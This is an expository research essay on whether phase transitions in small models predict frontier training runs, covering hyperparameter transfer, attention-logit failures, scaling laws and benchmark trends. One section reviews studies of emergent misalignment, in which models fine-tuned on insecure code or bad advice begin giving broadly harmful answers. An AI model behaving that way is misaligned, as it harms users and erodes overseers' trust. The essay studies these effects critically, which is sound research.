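Even a confirmed universality class isn't enough to locate the transition. The critical temperature of the two-dimensional Ising model is about 2.27 on a square grid, 3.64 on a triangular one and 1.52 on a honeycomb, in the same units, although the magnetization exponent is 1/8 on all three. At a temperature of 2.5, only the triangular magnet is magnetized. Similarly, changing the biases in an untrained network moves the boundary between order and chaos but doesn't change the exponents.

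For a frontier system, the location of the transition usually matters most. A developer wants to know how much training will produce a dangerous ability, and is unlikely to care how steeply some fluctuation grows near that point. The extrapolations that have worked so far relied instead on either a theory of very wide networks or a known cause of failure.

### Settings that transfer across widths

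Before training, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the spread of the starting weights. Finding good ones means training a model many times, which takes too much computation for the largest models. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found a way to do the search on a small model.

The difficulty is that the best learning rate normally changes with width. Consider a network with one input x, n hidden units and one output, and no nonlinearity. Its output is x times the sum of uᵢvᵢ, where uᵢ is the weight into hidden unit i and vᵢ the weight out of it. Under the usual rules, the incoming weights have a typical size of 1. One training step adds θuᵢ to each outgoing weight, where θ depends on the data and the learning rate, and this changes the output by

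θx(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) ≈ θnx

The same step therefore changes the output 64 times as much at a width of 8,192 as at 128. Dividing the learning rate of the outgoing weights by n removes this dependence on width. Yang and Hu's group derived similar rules for every layer, so that each training step has about the same effect at any width.

In their experiments with image classifiers, the best learning rate under the usual rules shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under the new rules, the best value for a width of 128 was also the best for 8,192. They then tuned a language model with 13 million parameters and used its settings for one with 350 million. They also tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, 168 times as many. The 350-million-parameter model beat the published results for BERT-large, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model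 beat those for a GPT-3 model of the same size. For the larger model, tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training.

This method comes close to meeting the conditions for extrapolation. It has a defined family of models and a size variable backed by theory, and the researchers fixed the settings before the large run. The error is less clear, because nobody searched for the best settings at 6.7 billion parameters. The large model beat a published result, which shows that the settings were good but not how close they were to the best. The theory covers only width. Transfer across depth, batch size and training time rests on experiments, and settings that limit overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, don't transfer.

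Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a simplified version of the rules in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*. This version kept the best learning rate stable across their model sizes, as intended, but did not lower the loss or make the models less sensitive to a poorly chosen learning rate.

Settings may also transfer for the simpler reason that large models work well with a wider range of them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) drew settings at random and counted how many gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best. The share rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A wider range of good settings would make many methods of choosing them appear to work. Lourie and colleagues suggest this as a likely explanation, though they did not test the rules from *Tensor Programs V*.

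### Predicting a training failure

Some large models fail in training at settings that work for smaller ones. One cause is that the raw scores that go into softmax in the attention layers grow too large, so nearly all the attention goes to a single position. Researchers encountered this problem in an image model with 22 billion parameters.

Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the failure in small transformers by raising the learning rate. The fix used in the large model also worked in the small ones. It normalizes the query and key vectors before multiplying them to compute each attention score. A second failure seen in large models, in which the scores for output tokens become extremely negative, appeared in a model with only 2.4 million parameters.

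They then tried to predict a failure. They recorded the largest attention score in models of several sizes and found that training broke down whenever this score exceeded about 10,000. A curve fitted to the smaller models predicted that the next size, with 4.8 billion parameters, would pass that level at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained this model without the remedy, and it failed, with a largest score close to the predicted value.

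A separate experiment supports the idea that large scores cause the failure. When the researchers forced the scores in a 10-million-parameter model to be large, the loss worsened once the scores reached about 1,000. At 10,000, the model performed worse than one that predicts each token only from the token just before it.

This is one of the best examples of extrapolation from small models, because Wortsman and colleagues made a specific prediction that the large run could have refuted. However, they tested it in a single run, on a model only about four times as large as their 1.2-billion-parameter one.

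The prediction worked because the researchers measured a quantity that changed smoothly before the failure. The loss might have shown no sign of the problem until the run that broke down. An abrupt outcome can therefore be predictable without a phase transition, if someone knows which quantity is approaching a limit. The researchers' method does not cover sudden loss spikes, which they connect to the edge of stability.

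Wortsman and colleagues found that larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate, while Lourie and colleagues found that more settings work well for larger models. Wortsman's group averaged the drop in performance over a fixed range of learning rates and kept the number of training steps the same, whereas Lourie's group counted settings close to the best and increased the data along with the model. Both findings could hold if a larger model has more good settings but also fails more badly at the worst ones.

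### Predicting the loss

Researchers predict a language model's loss with a scaling law, usually of the form

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Earlier studies found such laws unreliable for models with fewer than about 100 million parameters.

Lourie and colleagues argue that the real problem was poor tuning. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million, eight times the largest size in the fit. When they tried 4 random settings per model size, they saw no law. With 64 settings the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Reducing the learning rate during training also cut the squared error of the prediction by 98%.

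Good settings are rarer in smaller models, which helps explain this. At 4 million parameters, 4 random settings have a 28% chance of including one within 0.1 bits per character of the best. At 134 million, the chance is 73%, and the smaller model needs 16 settings to match it. Trying the same number of settings at every size therefore makes small models look worse than they are. It could even create a false transition, in which an ability seems to require a larger model even though small models would have it with good settings.

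Extrapolating further is riskier because small models reveal very little about E. Suppose that x is a model's size divided by 4 million parameters, and consider two possible laws:

L = 2 + 2/x^0.2

L = 1.5 + 2.5/x^0.153

They differ by less than 0.01 between 4 and 32 million parameters, but by about 0.05 at 256 million and 0.27 at 400 billion. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs per size, their estimates of E also varied too much to be helpful.

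They also tested the method on a design question the field had already settled, whether a transformer should normalize signals before or after each block's computation. They trained models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as five runs with a billion parameters. Normalizing before was easier to tune and gave better results near the sizes tested, which agrees with current practice. The long-range forecast was ambiguous because it depended on E. Normalizing before stayed ahead if both designs had the same E, but normalizing after eventually did better if each had its own.

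### Scores that don't follow the loss

A lower loss is useful mainly because it tends to come with better performance on tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had predicted scores from the loss. Scores improved smoothly along the expected curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse as the loss fell (inverse scaling), changed direction (as in a U-shaped curve), jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend.

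Results on the same task also sometimes differed between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices. On a test of conversational question answering, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better.

Some of these irregularities may have ordinary causes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend seemed to be missing in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Averaging over seeds can also produce a U-shape, as Zhao and colleagues found in a counting task. Suppose successful runs score 70%, 80% and 90% at three sizes and failed runs score zero. If 60%, 40% and 80% of runs succeed, the averages are 42%, 32% and 72%, even though the successful runs improve steadily.

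These results are compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss have nearly the same scores. If the training data stay the same, the loss can determine the score even when the curve relating the two bends in a way that doesn't show up in small models. A researcher could then use the loss to compare two designs, but not to forecast when a particular ability will appear. Lourie, Cho and colleagues accept this limit and add that changing the training data breaks the link between loss and ability.

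### Does emergent misalignment have a transition?

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. The dataset contained only insecure computer code, but the model also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It is a good test of extrapolation because it matters for safety, and because Turner and colleagues reproduced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and reported a sharp transition.

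Turner and colleagues trained a very small add-on to the model and followed the path of its weights. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on a 14-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on risky financial advice. At each step, they compared the directions from the current position to the positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is −1 on a straight path, 0 at a right-angle turn and 1 if the path doubles back.

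The model became misaligned, and its training path turned sharply near step 200. But the turn did not reappear when Rao and colleagues later trained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again. Across training, such turns did not reliably accompany misalignment. Another apparent jump, in which 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment permanently, largely disappeared once the good answers were about as long as the bad ones.

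Arnold and Lörch looked for order parameters in the model's outputs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report that alignment accounts for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and declines last, after changes in style and persona. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) adapts a method from physics that looks for changes in the distribution of outputs, so that nobody has to choose an order parameter by intuition. Applied to emergent misalignment, a general method like this could easily pick up the change in style instead of the decline in alignment.

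Schreiber and Goldstein come closest to locating the onset at several sizes. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two became misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. For every run that became misaligned, they found the last checkpoint at which the two copies did not differ significantly:

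| Model | Parameters | Last safe step, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 24 and 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 8 and 8 |

The onset doesn't move predictably with size. The two DeepSeek models are a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to act as an assistant. They are the same size, yet one was safe until step 36 and the other only until step 8. Models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more, so earlier training may matter as much as size.

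The last safe step isn't a good measure of a transition point either, because it depends on how large the effect is. By the end of training, the gap on a ten-point scale was 4.42 in one DeepSeek run and 1.21 in one Qwen run. If both gaps had grown linearly and the test could detect a gap of 0.5, it would first detect one around step 5 for DeepSeek and step 17 for Qwen, even though neither had a transition. The learning rate also differed between models, so their steps aren't directly comparable.

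Schreiber and Goldstein find that the severity of misalignment rises with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models. The correlation comes mainly from the few largest models. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, so any minimum size for misalignment depends on the data, though this advice is also closer in subject to the test questions.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, with one seed each. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased, so the overall rate may be a poor order parameter.

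Other evidence suggests gradual change. In most cases examined in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment rose logarithmically as training loss fell. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that harmful answers were more common for prompts that the original model represented as similar to the fine-tuning data. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This helps predict which prompts will produce harmful answers, but not when the change happens or how it depends on model size.

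The fraction of bad examples in the fine-tuning data would be a better control parameter than training time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that broad misalignment depends on this fraction, and *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) examines how much incorrect data a model can tolerate. A proper test would vary the fraction in one family of models at four or more sizes, with about 50 seeds per setting at the smaller sizes. If there is a transition, it should become sharper as model size increases, and the fractions at which it occurs in the smaller models should predict the fraction at which it occurs in the largest. This experiment is feasible because fine-tuning takes far less compute than training from scratch.

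### What changes besides size

Frontier systems differ from small research models in more than size. Developers change the mixture of training text, the optimizer and often the architecture between generations. A scaling law fitted to one mixture may then fail to predict abilities, even if it still describes the loss for that mixture.

Reinforcement learning adds another difference between small and large models, which scaling laws for predicting text do not cover. It rewards a model for its own outputs, so the training data change as the model changes. A small model that rarely succeeds at a task gets few rewards to learn from, while a larger one that succeeds slightly more often may improve quickly. This could look like a threshold in size even if the initial difference in skill was small.

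Tools and surrounding software can change a model's result even when its weights stay the same. The ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with two kinds of supporting software. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing context. A small model tested without such support might fail a task it could otherwise do.

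The final obstacle is that outsiders usually see one finished model without any record of its training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues note that experiments now cost developers more than the final training run, so developers probably already have many of the smaller runs that a scaling test would need. Publishing measurements from those runs, even without the weights, would let other researchers check whether a prediction came before the result and how large its error was.

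### Jumps and steady trends at the frontier

Progress at the frontier can look abrupt or steady depending on the measure. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September 2026 it was 62.7% on the comparable standard software. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, kept rising by about 14 to 16 points a year, according to figures it published that month.

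Part of the contrast comes from the percentage scale. The foundation reported a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. The log-odds of the scores, ln(p/(1 − p)), were about −5.3 in March, −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September, a rise of roughly one unit a month in both intervals. Three scores from different models can't establish a trend, but they show how a fairly steady rise in log-odds can look like a jump when plotted as a percentage. An index that combines many tests also smooths out jumps that happen at different times.

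Neither series is a test for a phase transition, because each point is a different system with different data and training, and no one can hold time fixed as a control parameter while varying the size. The series also lack repeated runs, so susceptibility cannot be measured.

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) claims to see phases in a comparison of two models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Anderson recorded the models' internal states during more than 25,000 chains of reasoning and counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation. For legal reasoning, the number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, which Anderson calls crystallization. It hardly changed for science (237 and 235) and stayed at 501 for mathematics, and Anderson calls both liquid. Code formed more distinct clusters in the larger model, a pattern Anderson calls a lattice.

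Comparing only two sizes can show a difference, but not whether the change between them was sudden. The models also belong to different generations, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so size is not the only thing that changed. The value 501 appears three times, for law in the smaller model and for mathematics in both. This may mean the measurement had an upper limit. If so, it could have missed a change in mathematics.

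### Should researchers study large runs as phase transitions?

The best argument for using small models to study frontier systems is that stages shared by models of many sizes are more likely to carry over to a larger model than the peculiarities of any one network. The formation of induction heads seems to be such a stage, and the argument doesn't require it to be a critical point in the strict sense. Knowing the stages would also help with safety testing. Test results from one checkpoint are some guide to the next while a model changes slowly, but an abrupt reorganization can make them useless. Tracking the local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, can reveal changes that don't show up in the overall loss.

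Some supporters go further and argue that a model is easier to steer during a transition, so safety training should need much less data then. This is speculative but easy to test in small models, by giving the same safety training before, during and after a known transition. They also argue that monitoring takes few resources, so it would be worthwhile even if only a few of the suspected transitions were real. This seems a good reason to measure transitions, but a less convincing one to time safety training by a marker, because developers could be misled by a false marker, like the turn that Rao and colleagues could not reproduce, and concentrate their effort at the wrong moment.

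The opposing view is that the transitions in small models mostly reflect the small tasks they are trained on. Modular addition has a single exact rule, and the network trains on the same few thousand sums repeatedly. In the task with hidden sets of input bits, finding part of a set does not improve the network's predictions. Experimenters chose such tasks because they make learning abrupt and easy to analyse. Predicting ordinary text requires a huge number of skills, many of which a model can learn partially, and a frontier model trains on most of its text only a few times. Even in solvable models, replacing softmax with linear attention changes the order of a transition, so there is little reason to expect a transition to stay the same when the task, data and architecture all change.

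The successful extrapolations fit this second view fairly well. The effect of a training step and the growth of attention scores depend on how transformers work at any size, whereas the location of a grokking transition depends on the task. Induction heads are a partial exception, because copying earlier text is useful in almost any document and models of many sizes learn to do it.

Induction heads would therefore be a good test of the first view. Researchers could measure when the heads form at four or more sizes of Pythia, with ten seeds at each, and fit a formula for how the timing depends on model size and batch size. They could then publish a prediction, with an error bar, for a much larger model before its training begins. A correct prediction would show that at least one stage of a large training run can be forecast from small models, though not that the change is a phase transition.
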